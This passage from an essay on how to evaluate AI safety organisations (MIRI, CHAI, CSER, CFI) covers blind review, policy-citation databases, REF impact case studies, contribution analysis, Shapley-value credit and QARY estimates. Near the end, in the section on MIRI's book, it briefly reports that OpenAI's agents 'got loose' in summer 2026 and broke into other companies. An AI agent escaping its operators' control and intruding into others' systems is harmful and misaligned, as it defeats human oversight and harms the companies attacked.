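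It isn't obvious which organisations this helps. A reader who can't follow a proof may be too impressed by it, which would favour MIRI and CHAI. The same reader can spot the weak arguments in a policy report, and may mark it down for faults that are just as common in the mathematics but harder to see there.

Blind reading, in which an evaluator removes author and organisation names, should reduce the effects of friendship and reputation. It would help most with work that could have come from several places, such as a policy report that might be from CSER, CFI or an Oxford group. It would help little with MIRI's decision theory, because anyone qualified to judge it would probably recognise the style and may well have read the paper already. Judges would also lose useful information, such as whether an author's earlier predictions came true.

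An evaluator can test how much the names on papers affect judgements by giving half of the judges the original papers and the other half anonymous copies. If the first group values a paper at three times some standard work and the second group values it at twice that work, the name may be adding about 50% to the paper's rating. With only a few judges, this difference could easily be due to chance, so the test needs a larger panel than either of NunoSempere's experiments had.

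Mixed panels address specialists' tendency to favour their own kind of work. A panel for these four organisations could include machine-learning researchers, mathematicians, lawyers and former officials, with some members who have never taken money from the field's main donors. Open Philanthropy's difficulty in finding qualified judges suggests that such a panel would be hard to recruit. Outsiders may also mark a paper down because they don't believe in the risk it addresses, even if it handles the problem well.

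Evaluators could ask separate questions about technical quality and value for safety. A mathematician with no opinion about superintelligence can still say whether a proof is correct and whether the result is new. Someone else can judge whether the result, if correct, would make AI safer. The evaluator should then publish each group's answers separately. If technical judges put CHAI first and former officials put CSER first, an average would hide the most useful result, which is that the ranking depends on whether the reader expects safety to come from better engineering or better rules.

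In 2021 Larks also asked each organisation he contacted which other organisation it would most like to see funded. This drew on their knowledge without making them judge their own work. The most common answer was the Long-Term Future Fund, far ahead of any research organisation. The next most common was to fund something that seemed short of money, which was sensible but didn't help to compare CSER with MIRI. Larks thought most of the answers were honest, but some organisations declined to choose, and the method favours groups that everyone already knows.

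## Tracing influence on governments and AI developers

Expert readers can judge whether a paper is sound, but not whether anyone acted on it. A civil servant might use a policy paper from Cambridge when drafting a law, and an engineer might use a machine-learning paper from Berkeley when deciding how to train a model. An evaluator can look for the same kinds of evidence in both cases.

### A ladder of evidence

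The table ranks evidence of influence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Governance research | Technical research |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | A speech or report names the centre | A company's blog names the method |
| Citation | An official document cites the paper | A model's documentation cites the paper |
| Reuse | A law repeats the paper's wording or an unusual proposal | A training process uses the method |
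| Testimony | The official who decided credits the paper | The engineer who decided credits the paper |
| Counterfactual account | Evidence of what the government would have done otherwise | Evidence of what the developer would have done otherwise |

Sending advice to a government doesn't count as even the lowest level of influence. Avin, Sundaram and colleagues, in *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, gave a parliamentary inquiry CSER's views on how to define and classify extreme risks. Parliament published the submission online, but this proves only that CSER sent it.

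A citation is better evidence of influence, since whoever wrote the official document at least knew about the research. But they may have added the reference after making up their mind, or cited the paper to disagree with it.

Reused wording is stronger evidence of influence. California's 2025 law on advanced AI covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it describes this threshold in nearly the same words as President Biden's 2023 executive order. Two sets of drafters are unlikely to have chosen that wording independently, so California's almost certainly took it from the order, perhaps through an earlier bill.

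Testimony can reveal things that no document records, such as which report an official had on her desk. But officials forget, and they like to be polite to people who have helped them. The remarks by members of Congress about MIRI's book are weaker evidence than ordinary testimony because the public knows of them only through MIRI.

None of this establishes *counterfactual impact*, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the organisation. If a decision has value V, and the organisation raised its probability from p0 to p1, then

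counterfactual impact = (p1 − p0) × V

Suppose a new rule would reduce risk by 100 units, and a centre's report raised its chance of passing from 80% to 85%. The report's expected impact is 5 units. This would be true even if a minister truthfully testified that the whole rule came from the report, because without it she would probably have used someone else's.

Sometimes an organisation only makes a decision happen sooner. If its report leads a government to adopt a rule that it would have adopted two years later anyway, the organisation should get credit for only those two years of the rule's benefits.

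The order of the ladder is not strict. For example, a clause copied word for word into a statute is better evidence of influence than an official's vague remark that a paper was "useful".

### What policy-citation databases record

Overton is a database that collects policy documents and links them to the research they cite. Penn Libraries call it the largest of its kind, with over 20 million works from more than 45,000 organisations. An evaluator can search for a CSER paper by title to find the policy documents that refer to it. In *Overton*, Szomszor and Adie (2022) analysed the database's contents, including its growth, its spread across countries and languages, and the subjects of the research that policy documents cite.

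Overton's *Using policy related metrics responsibly in research assessment* describes the company's definition of "policy document" as broad and subjective. The definition includes think tank reports, so a paper with ten policy citations may have been cited only by think tanks and not by any government.

Citation habits also differ between institutions. Government bodies make up about 42% of the sources in Overton's database and produce 75% of the documents, but their documents are the least likely to contain scholarly references. By mid-2025, only about 8% of all documents in the database had any. Overton estimates very roughly that think-tank documents have twice as many scholarly references on average as government documents, and that those of intergovernmental organisations have many times more. A centre that advises the United Nations could therefore have far more policy citations than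 one that advises a ministry, even if both have the same influence.

Overton also warns that its database may lack older documents and that some documents never appear online. The database does not capture private briefings or MIRI's conversations in Congress.

A lack of citations is therefore weak evidence that nobody used a paper. Suppose that officials who rely on a paper cite it only 10% of the time. If they rely on it for five separate documents, the chance that none of the five cites it is

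0.9^5 ≈ 59%

Searching for an organisation is harder than searching for a paper. When the United Nations University (UNU) tested Overton on its own institutes, searches by affiliation missed those without an entry in a standard register of research organisations. A full-text search could still find their names, though UNU treats a mention as weaker evidence than a citation. Full-text search should work for "Centre for the Study of Existential Risk", which is a distinctive name, but would work badly for MIRI and CHAI, the abbreviations of the two Berkeley organisations. Miri is also a city in Malaysia, and health ministries often deal with the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which is also abbreviated to CHAI.

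### Impact case studies

British universities have a strong reason to document their influence. The Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national assessment, guides about £2 billion of research funding a year. In the next round, REF 2029 (2025), a quarter of each subject's score will depend on *impact case studies*, in which a university explains how its research changed something outside academia.

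Panels of academics and research users judge each case study on reach, meaning how widely people felt the effect, and significance, meaning how much difference it made. According to the University of Warwick's guidance for staff, the best cases get four stars and the weakest eligible ones get one, while a case with little or no impact is unclassified. The REF doesn't publish scores for individual case studies, so a donor can read what a centre claimed but not how the panel scored it.

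Universities submitted 6,781 case studies to REF 2021. One of them, the University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, is about CSER. It doesn't mention CFI, although one of the listed researchers, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, ran a programme on the future of AI. Cambridge submitted it under philosophy, but universities file case studies by subject rather than by research centre, so work from CFI could also appear under law or computer science.

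The table lists five of the case study's claims about AI or long-term policy. The evidence for them varies a great deal.

| Claim | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|
| A 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, written with an Oxford centre, influenced security policy | Footnotes in a House of Lords report and in a report from a US government programme |
| CSER had "a significant influence" on the European Commission's white paper on AI | A copy of the advice CSER sent |
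| CSER's research led to a parliamentary group for future generations | A statement from the group's coordinator |
| CSER's work led to a draft Future Generations Bill | A statement from the group's co-chair, Lord Bird |
| OpenAI delayed publishing some results in 2019, as the report on malicious uses advised | A statement from a manager at the Partnership on AI, an industry coalition |

The two footnotes are genuine citations, but they don't show that either body changed its position. The claim about the white paper has the weakest support, because the only evidence listed for it is CSER's own submission. The Commission may have taken the advice, and an evaluator could check by comparing the submission with drafts of the white paper from before and after the Commission received it.

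The best evidence is counterfactual testimony from people involved in the parliamentary group and the bill. The group's coordinator wrote that it "would not exist" without CSER's research, and Lord Bird confirmed the same about his campaign and the draft bill, which includes some of CSER's recommendations. But CSER's researchers set up the group themselves and ran its secretariat for the first year, so its existence is weak evidence that they can persuade anyone else. Informal groups of this kind can't make law, and a draft bill doesn't change the law until Parliament passes it. Neither was mainly about AI, although the group held events on technological risks.

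A university can also leave out its failures. Under the impact rules for REF 2029, institutions should choose their "strongest examples", which need not be representative of the subject's research. The number of case studies depends on how many staff a subject has, with three required for 20 to 39.99 full-time staff.

Suppose two departments with 30 staff each submit three excellent case studies. One tried 6 projects to get them and the other tried 60. If every project cost £100,000, the first department spent £200,000 per success and the second spent £2 million. Their submissions could still look identical, and neither would include a project that made matters worse.

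The rules published in December 2025 require a counterfactual argument. Research "underpinned" an impact only if the impact would not have happened, or would have been much smaller, without it. Each case study can list up to ten sources to support its claims. These should come from outside the university, so a copy of CSER's own advice would not be enough. The panels won't normally see these sources, but the REF team will check a sample of them in audits.

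The new rules also drop the requirement that the research be of at least two-star quality. They exclude effects on academic research, so a centre can't claim credit for starting an academic field, but they count preventing harm. Cambridge could therefore submit work by CSER or CFI that led a government to make AI safer between August 2020 and July 2028. Submissions are due by 24 November 2028, and results are due in December 2029.

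MIRI and CHAI are American and have no reason to write case studies like those on CSER. An evaluator who relied on case studies would have a polished list of CSER's successes and no equivalent for the other two.

### Contribution analysis

One way to check these claims is *contribution analysis*, a method the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed for programmes that can't be tested with an experiment. Mayne set out its six steps in ILAC's *Contribution Analysis*. The claim about OpenAI makes a good example.

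The evaluator first states the question and decides how much certainty the answer needs. Here the question is whether the 2018 report contributed to OpenAI's decision in February 2019 to withhold the full version of GPT-2, a language model. The evaluator should also ask whether a contribution of any importance is plausible. In this case it is, because OpenAI was a small company and its staff knew the people who wrote the report.

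The report recommended more caution about publishing AI research. The theory of change is that people at OpenAI read it, agreed with it, and applied the advice when they had a model they thought others could misuse. This assumes that they would have been less cautious without the report.

In the third step, the evaluator gathers existing evidence, including evidence for other explanations. OpenAI delayed the release, citing misuse. But in its April 2018 charter, it had already said that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. OpenAI employees had also helped write the report on malicious uses. The company may have been following CSER's advice, or its own staff may have put their existing opinions into both documents.

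In the fourth step, the evaluator would assemble the story and identify its weak points. There is little doubt that the report advised caution or that OpenAI was cautious, but it is uncertain whether the report changed anyone's mind. In the fifth step, the evaluator would look for evidence on that point, perhaps by interviewing the people who made the decision or asking to see what they wrote about publication before 2018. In the last step, the evaluator would revise the story and, if it is still weak, repeat the process.

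On the public evidence, the report probably contributed somewhat to the decision, at least by giving people a shared argument. The case study suggests a larger influence with its phrase "in accordance with the CSER recommendation", but its supporting statement came from the Partnership on AI, which did not make the decision.

BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis* describes a full study of this type, on whether two forestry research centres had improved forest management in six Congo Basin countries. The evaluators interviewed 65 people, reviewed 130 documents and carried out three case studies. They concluded that the centres had contributed most through national management standards and the criteria for certifying timber companies. Evaluators could examine CSER's or CFI's part in AI standards in a similar way, but this would cost far more than a search in Overton.

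Mayne distinguishes what a programme controls, what it influences directly, and what it influences only through others. A centre controls its reports and may directly influence the officials it meets. It has only indirect influence over whether those officials' rules make AI safer, and evidence of indirect influence is the hardest to get. An evaluator can stop tracing influence earlier if other research has already established the remaining links. A vaccination programme, for example, only has to show that it vaccinated people, because earlier studies showed that the vaccine works. AI governance has few results that evaluators could use in this way.

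Mayne later argued that an evaluator needs a causal story that fits the evidence, and that the opinions of the people involved should not be central to a claim of contribution. This is stricter than the REF, where a signed statement from a beneficiary can provide much of the support for a claim.

Contribution analysis can't measure how large an effect was. Itad's *Tools and Tips* (2021), a guide to using the method on advocacy, warns against using it for questions about return on investment, which include AI safety yield. A donor can use contribution analysis to decide which of CSER's claims are worth quantifying, but will need another method to quantify them.

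### A governance case: controlling computing power

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) proposed that governments use computing power, or "compute", to regulate AI. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. Governments can count chips and withhold them, which they can't easily do with data or algorithms. One of the paper's proposals was an international register of AI chips.

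The Cambridge centres played a real part in the paper. Its third author, Haydn Belfield, listed CFI as his affiliation, and Shahar Avin listed CSER. Two more of the nineteen authors, Adrian Weller and Diane Coyle, worked elsewhere in the university. Five were at OpenAI and others were at the Centre for the Governance of AI, so the paper was far from solely a Cambridge project.

Governments now regulate AI by compute in several places, but the paper appeared on 14 February 2024, too late to be credited with this. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 operations, and in December 2023 negotiators for the European Union agreed to put a threshold of 10^25 operations in the AI Act.

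California's law came after the 2024 paper, but its wording comes from the executive order. Some of the paper's authors had been writing about compute for years, and their earlier work may have influenced the officials who chose these thresholds. If so, an evaluator who starts with the famous 2024 paper would credit it with influence it didn't have and overlook the earlier work.

The paper's more unusual proposals are a better test. In May 2025, American legislators introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check the location of some exported AI chips. This requirement is similar to the paper's idea of a register, but several think tanks had also proposed location checks, so the similarity is not enough to credit Sastry and colleagues. An evaluator would need to ask the staff who drafted the bill what they had read.

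Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the paper, chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which a group of governments supports. A citation there would be weaker evidence of influence than one in a document by officials with no connection to the paper, because Bengio would in part be citing himself.

CSER and CFI helped to write a clear account of a policy that governments had already begun to adopt. The account may have helped officials defend or extend that policy, but it appeared too late to have prompted the early thresholds. Showing that it influenced later rules would require testimony or distinctive wording that reappears in those rules.

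### A technical case: learning what people want

CHAI's best-known idea goes back to *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which describes a game where a robot has to learn a goal that only its human partner knows. The robot starts with a range of guesses about the goal and improves them by watching what the person does. The person also benefits when the robot understands the goal, so it can make sense for them to act in ways that teach it.

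A small invented example shows why such a robot might hold back. A robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want tea or juice. The owner then picks up the kettle, which people do 90% of the time when they want tea and 20% of the time when they want juice. The robot's new estimate is

probability of tea = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 82%

If the right drink earns 10 points and the wrong one loses 20, making tea immediately has an expected value of about 4.5. Asking first loses 1 point but guarantees the right drink, for a total of 9, so the robot should ask. A robot that had received only the goal "make tea" would never ask, even if the goal was a mistake.

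Finding the best strategy in such a game takes a lot of computation. One way is to convert the game into a standard planning problem in which some facts are hidden, but the number of possible actions then grows exponentially with the number of things the person might care about. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by using the fact that the person already knows the goal. They also dropped the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. In the larger problems they could now solve, the person's best strategy included teaching, and the robot learned to interpret the person's actions as teaching.

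Russell and Hadfield-Menell worked on both papers with others at Berkeley, so the second paper is progress within the group, not evidence that anyone else adopted the idea.

There is little public evidence that AI companies use the approach in which a model treats the person's goal as unknown while it works. They usually collect people's ratings of a model's answers instead, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the first to score well according to the second, which stays fixed. This method descends largely from other research on learning from human comparisons.

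In 2025, a Berkeley group that included Russell and Anca Dragan was still presenting games of this kind as an alternative to the companies' method. The group tested the idea with an assistant that helped people build houses in the video game *Minecraft*. The large developers had probably not switched by then, or the group would have had little need to argue for the alternative. But companies keep most details of their training secret, so some may use parts of the idea without saying so.

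Today's AI assistants often ask what a user means, much as the robot in the example does. This resemblance is no better evidence of influence than the one between the Chip Security Act and the 2024 paper. An assistant could have learned to ask questions because the people rating its answers liked them. Dragan has also led AI safety work at Google DeepMind, so the idea could have reached the company through her work there rather than through a paper.

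CHAI cannot make a company change its training, just as CSER cannot make a parliament pass a law. The two cases therefore don't support the view, sometimes held, that technical work acts on AI directly while governance work has to go through politics. A company may ignore a good method because it is expensive, and a minister may ignore good advice because it is unpopular.

A developer can test a new method by comparing a model trained with it to one trained without it. A government can't test a law this way, because it can't both pass the law and not pass it in the same year. But the developer's experiment would measure only the method's effect. It wouldn't establish whether someone else would have invented the method a year later if CHAI had not existed.

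### Sharing credit for a joint result

Governance and technical work often depend on each other. For example, a law that requires monitoring of AI chips is useless without a monitoring technique, which in turn does nothing if no chip owner has to use it. Suppose a technical group develops the technique and a governance group gets the law passed. Together they produce a benefit of 100, but either alone would have produced nothing.

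Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the usual formula for counterfactual credit:

credit of a group = value of the world with it − value of the world without it

The benefit would have been zero without the technical group, so that group's credit is 100. The same is true of the governance group, so their credits sum to 200, although the benefit was only 100. If each group claims 100 in its annual report, both claims are true, but a donor who adds them up will think the field has achieved twice as much as it has. The REF allows this double counting when two universities each made a distinct contribution to the same impact.

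Sempere, whose quick assessment of CSER's staff came two years later, recommended the *Shapley value* instead. To calculate it, imagine the groups joining one at a time, and credit each with the value it adds when it arrives. Then average over every possible order. For n groups,

Shapley value of i = sum over all sets S without i of [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where s is the number of groups in S and v(S) is the benefit that those groups could produce without the others. With two groups there are two orders. Whichever group joins last adds the whole 100, and each is last once, so each gets 50.

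If a second governance group could have got the same law passed, the benefit would still require the technical group and at least one governance group, A or B. The three groups can be ordered in six ways.

| Order of joining | Group that adds the 100 |
|---|---|
| Technical, A, B | A |
| Technical, B, A | B |
| A, Technical, B | Technical |
| A, B, Technical | Technical |
| B, Technical, A | Technical |
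| B, A, Technical | Technical |

The technical group adds the 100 in four of the six orders, and A and B do so in one each.

| Group | Counterfactual credit | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 100 | 66.7 |
| A | 0 | 16.7 |
| B | 0 | 16.7 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Counterfactual credit now adds up to the right total, but neither governance group gets any, because the other could have done the work. If a funder closed both groups for having no credit, the entire benefit would disappear.

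Organisations are rarely perfect substitutes. Suppose B could have got only a weaker law passed, with a benefit of 60, and would add nothing if A was already involved. A's counterfactual credit is then 40 and B's is still zero. The Shapley values become 60 for the technical group, 30 for A and 10 for B. The credit CSER deserves for a policy therefore depends partly on how good the next-best policy centre was, which evaluators cannot learn by studying CSER alone.

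### Objections to Shapley values

Shapley values can lead a donor to the wrong decision. Suppose the technical group already has its money and will certainly finish its work, while the governance group still needs 60, in the same units as the benefit. Funding the governance group would produce a gain of 100 for a cost of 60, so the donor should fund it. A donor who compared the cost with the group's Shapley value of 50 would refuse.

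Defenders of Shapley values can answer with a case where neither group has money and each needs 60. Two donors consider one group each, and each assumes that the other will pay. Both see a benefit of 100 for 60, so together they spend 120 on something worth 100. Both would have refused if they had used Shapley values. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* defends Shapley values for such joint work, arguing that careless counterfactual reasoning leads people to miscount their own contribution.

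The defence is weaker if the donors can talk to each other, because they can then treat the two grants as a single decision, compare 120 with 100, and decline without calculating any Shapley values. If they can't talk, each can still estimate how likely the other is to pay. A careful counterfactual estimate is better for choosing the next grant. Shapley values are suited to dividing credit for past work without double-counting.

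Both methods are hard to reconcile with estimates of benefit per dollar. Côté and Steuwer (2022) objected to charity assessments that assume benefits change smoothly with the scale of the work, in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*. In the monitoring example, the full benefit of 100 arrives only with the second payment of 60, so the average of 100/120, or about 0.83 per unit of money, doesn't match the return on either payment.

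Calculating Shapley values also requires information that nobody has. For n groups, the evaluator must estimate what each of the 2^n possible combinations would have achieved. The paper on compute lists fifteen institutions, so a full calculation would require 32,768 estimates, nearly all of them about collaborations that never took place. An evaluator can reduce the work by combining the institutions into a few larger groups or by taking a random sample of the orders in which they could join, but must still guess what each remaining combination would have achieved.

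Combining groups creates a further problem because the result depends on which groups the evaluator counts separately. In the original example, the technical and governance groups got 50 each. If the governance group consists of two teams, both essential, the evaluator could treat the technical group and the two teams as equals and give each 33.3. The governance side's share would then rise from 50 to 66.7, although nobody did anything differently. CSER and CFI could gain from being counted separately in this way, but they would lose if either could replace the other.

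It is best to treat teams as separate only if they make separate decisions, for instance because they have their own directors and budgets. This test would usually count CSER and CFI as separate, but it won't settle every case, since researchers at the two centres have run programmes together.

The method can also credit a group for work it could have done but didn't. In the main example, B gets 16.7 even if it never worked on the law, which seems odd in a record of past achievements. Leaving B out restores the 50–50 split but hides the fact that A was replaceable. An evaluator could publish both figures for A, 50 when counting only the groups that did the work and 16.7 when also counting possible replacements.

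## Valuing effects on people, reputation and the field

A researcher who trains at Cambridge and later does good work elsewhere may add nothing to the centre's publications or policy record. The centre has still had an *indirect effect*, meaning an effect on AI risk through other people's decisions. A *reputational effect* is an indirect effect that comes from changing how credible a person, organisation or subject appears. Training is easier to measure than reputation because an evaluator can at least find out who the students were.

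### Measuring training in research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, commissioned models to compare programmes that bring people into AI safety research. The models measure output in *quality-adjusted research years*, or QARYs. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The topic must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how AI systems cope with inputs meant to fool them. A more able scientist, or one with a more relevant topic, produces more than one QARY a year.

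Written as a yearly sum, the calculation for each participant is

QARYs = role × ability × sum over 60 years of (time on research × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

A scientist has a role weight of 1, a professor 10, and an engineer or PhD student 0.1. The time discount reduces the value of research by 20% for each year of delay, so six years of research done eight years from now are worth about one year today. CAIS discounts later research on the grounds that people who join a small field early help it grow. Someone who thinks the best safety work has to wait for more advanced AI could reverse the discount.

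The benefit of a programme is the participants' QARYs with it minus their QARYs without it. This counterfactual term removes the research they would have done anyway. In the simplest example, a $200,000 programme supports ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and 58 years of work ahead. Leaving out discounts,

10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 QARYs

or 58 per $1 million. The example assumes that none of them would otherwise have worked on anything relevant to safety. If half of that research would have happened anyway, the benefit falls to 5.8.

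*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) gives the estimates for working researchers, and a companion model covers students. For comparison, the last two rows show the effect of paying a very able person to do safety research.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship for school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
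| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize for detecting hidden faults in AI models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Conference workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Conference social event | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| One scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
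| One PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

According to these figures, a party at a conference is about 170 times as cost-effective as a scientist's salary. This is because the party cost only about $15 a head and is assumed to have made each guest's research very slightly more relevant for years afterwards. That change is too small to observe in a single career, and the party had no benefit if the change didn't happen.

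CAIS offered the numbers as a starting point for discussion. Many of the inputs were first guesses, and a result could differ by a factor of a thousand between two reasonable views of which research is relevant. CAIS was also assessing several of its own programmes, though one of them, the summer course, did badly.

The models don't cover any of the four organisations. To apply them to CFI's master's programme, an evaluator would need to know how many graduates go into safety research and how many of those would have done so without the degree. The second number is harder to estimate, because people who apply for a master's in AI ethics are already interested in the subject.

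### When a researcher leaves

A researcher's work still counts after she leaves the centre, whoever pays her salary. Suppose someone moves from CSER to a government AI institute and does ten years of research there with a relevance of 1. Without her time at CSER, she would have spent those years at an AI company on research with a relevance of 0.4. CSER's effect on her later career is

10 × (1 − 0.4) = 6 QARYs

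With the 20% discount, ten years are worth about 4.5, so the gain is about 2.7. If she would have joined the institute anyway, CSER gets no credit for the move, however good her work there is.

The same rule applies to a move in the other direction, from CSER to a company. Safety research at the company is weighted by its relevance, and ordinary product work has a weight of zero. The formula would allow a negative weight for research that mainly makes AI more capable, but the models use zero for irrelevant work.

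QARYs are a poor fit for careers in government. They assign no value to the labour of politicians or lobbyists, so a CSER researcher who became the official drafting an AI law would presumably count for zero. To assess the Cambridge centres fairly, an evaluator would have to invent a weight for officials. The weight for professors also has an odd effect, since someone who left a professorship to do identical research at a government institute would have their weight cut from 10 to 1.

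The formula also leaves out who would have filled the post if she hadn't. If the institute would otherwise have hired someone nearly as good, her move barely changes what the institute produces. The main effect is then on what the rejected applicant does instead.

### Why reputation is harder to measure

Cambridge's name may have made AI risk respectable to people who never met anyone from CSER. CSER claims a part in establishing the field, and this contribution could easily be worth more than all its papers. But others share the credit. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and the Puerto Rico conference, to which several organisations contributed, and its open letter followed within months. A machine-learning researcher who began taking AI risk seriously in 2015 probably couldn't say how much each of these influenced them.

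The effects also take years to appear. A student who was 18 when CSER began in 2012 is 32 in 2026 and may only now be reaching a job where her opinions matter. She has since had fourteen years of other influences, including AI systems.

Even a sudden change of opinion has many causes. In September 2026, public talk of AI killing everyone became much more common. The weekly newsletter *AI #185* describes some people who had already begun to admit that they feared this, and many more who did so after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Years of work by MIRI, CHAI and CSER may have made people readier to listen to him, but his resignation would probably have been news without that work.

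### What the evidence can establish

Repeated surveys of AI researchers can show whether opinion has changed. In surveys by the research group AI Impacts, the share of machine-learning researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022. But AI improved a great deal in those years, which could itself have changed researchers' minds. The surveys also began four years after CSER was founded, so they provide no earlier baseline. Asking respondents which organisations they know would help only a little, because people who already care about safety are more likely to have heard of CSER.

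Decision makers' own accounts can show that they noticed an influence and remember it, but they miss people who prefer to keep quiet. *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* reports that many of the American legislators, officials and aides who discussed MIRI's book before publication declined to comment publicly, often after praising it in private. Public testimony would therefore understate how highly policymakers in Washington regard the book.

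An evaluator can also compare AI safety with similar subjects that had no university home. If those subjects stayed small, prestige becomes a more plausible explanation for the growth of AI safety. One possible comparison is research on feeding people after a nuclear war, much of which has come from a small nonprofit. But commercial products made AI risk feel closer each year, and nuclear winter had no equivalent. Research on how language models work internally grew quickly, and much of the early work came from companies, so a subject can evidently grow without a university centre when businesses have their own reasons to pay for it. Such comparisons can show whether a university home was necessary, but they are too few and too different to estimate the size of its effect.

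### A documented minimum and a range

A rough calculation is still possible. Suppose a centre's standing raises by 1 percentage point the chance that each of 200 people enters the field, and that each person who enters works in it for ten years at half relevance. The expected gain is

200 × 0.01 × 10 × 0.5 = 10 adjusted years

The 1 point is a guess, as are the other inputs. The gain would be 1 year at 0.1 points and 50 years at 5 points. Applying the 20% discount would more than halve every result.

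No realistic study could make this estimate much more precise. If 5% of people like these would enter the field anyway, the centre's standing raises the share to 6%. Even a perfect experiment would need about 8,000 people in each of two groups to detect that difference reliably, and there are only 200.

It makes more sense to report both a documented minimum, which includes only effects with good evidence behind them, and the range of plausible values, with the assumption that produces each end. If one newcomer has emails from the time showing that she gave up another career because of the centre, the minimum is 1 × 10 × 0.5 = 5 years, and the range now runs from 5 to 50. These figures should be reported separately from direct effects such as papers and policies. A single total of 50 years would hide the difference between a centre with 50 years of research and one with 20 well-supported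 years of direct research and a speculative 30 from reputation.

Some evaluators prefer to score effects they can't measure as zero, and they have a good argument. Any organisation can easily claim to have changed attitudes in the field, and a donor who pays for such claims will end up rewarding self-promotion. Larks discounted MIRI's secret research for much the same reason.

But zero is also an estimate, and in this example it is a bad one. The centre brought in two extra people on average, and the evaluator would score that as zero only because 200 people are too few for a statistical test to detect the effect. The rule also hides harm, because a centre whose bad reputation drove two people away would get the same score as one that attracted two.

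For an organisation with no documented cases, the minimum should be zero, but the maximum should be higher unless there is evidence against a larger effect. An evaluator can sometimes find such evidence. An effect of 5 points means that about ten of the 200 people joined because of the centre. If the evaluator interviews everyone who joined and nobody says the centre played any part in their decision, 50 years is no longer believable and the maximum should be lowered.

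### The reach of MIRI's book

Alignment-focused organisations should get the same treatment. MIRI's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, clearly reached a large audience, but its place on the bestseller list is weak evidence that the readers were new to the subject. MIRI (2026) told its supporters that the book might never have made the list without their help. A commenter on *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* wondered what the ranking meant when the book had so few Amazon reviews. The fundraiser that followed was MIRI's best ever but reached only 56% of its target, and most MIRI donors already agree with it.

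The translations and the reviews by people with no reason to flatter the book are better evidence of new readers. MIRI reported that the book was out in seven other languages by June 2026. Kraus (2025) reviewed it in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* for Lawfare, a publication on national security law. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, faulted its evidence but called it the nearest thing to a standard statement of the case for AI doom. They say critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world. A book that opponents like these feel they have to answer has some standing in the debate.

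In January 2026 Representative Brad Sherman held the book up at a congressional hearing and recommended it. The book's influence on him is unclear, because he had already given a speech about superintelligence in 2007. It can't have been what first made him worry, but perhaps it gave him a reason to raise the subject that day.

Senator Bernie Sanders is a stronger case. In March 2026 he posted a video of a conversation in Berkeley with Yudkowsky, Soares and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (yomoyomo, *触媒としての人工知能*, 2026). Sanders asked them for the worst case, and Yudkowsky told him to assume that everyone dies. The next month Sanders hosted a forum on the existential threat of AI. In September he announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, the first such call by a prominent American politician, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

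A national ban is close to what MIRI wants, and the order of events is consistent with MIRI having influenced Sanders. But he came to Berkeley already worried about AI and robots, and Kokotajlo doesn't work for MIRI. There were also other reasons for alarm that year. Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's forum name) and Sabien (2026) themselves recall in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that OpenAI's agents got loose over the summer and broke into other companies. MIRI probably contributed to the bill, but we can't tell how much without an account from Sanders or his staff.

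The book has therefore had at least some documented influence on how a few politicians talk about AI, and its full effect could be very large. MIRI reported that producing and promoting the book cost far more than it earned. At the end of 2025, MIRI was still hoping to hire someone to measure which of its messages worked.

### Stuart Russell's public role

CHAI's best-known public voice is its founder, Stuart Russell. He wrote a popular book on the danger of badly specified objectives, *Human Compatible* (2019), and gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021. In 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and testified about AI to a US Senate subcommittee. These impressive platforms gave him access to an audience, but there is no good public evidence of how many people he persuaded.

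It is also unclear how much of this to credit to CHAI. Russell and Peter Norvig published the first edition of what became the standard AI textbook in 1995, two decades before CHAI existed. The BBC and the Senate might well have invited him anyway because of the textbook, and he probably added more to CHAI's reputation than CHAI added to his. CHAI's share is whatever the centre contributed, such as research for him to talk about. The minimum estimate of that share could reasonably be zero, even if Russell himself has been very influential.

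MIRI has a better claim to credit for its book, because Yudkowsky and Soares worked there and its staff ran the campaign. An evaluator who credits CHAI with all of Russell's influence should, for consistency, also consider crediting CFI with some of it, since he led CFI's Berkeley branch.

### When influence does harm

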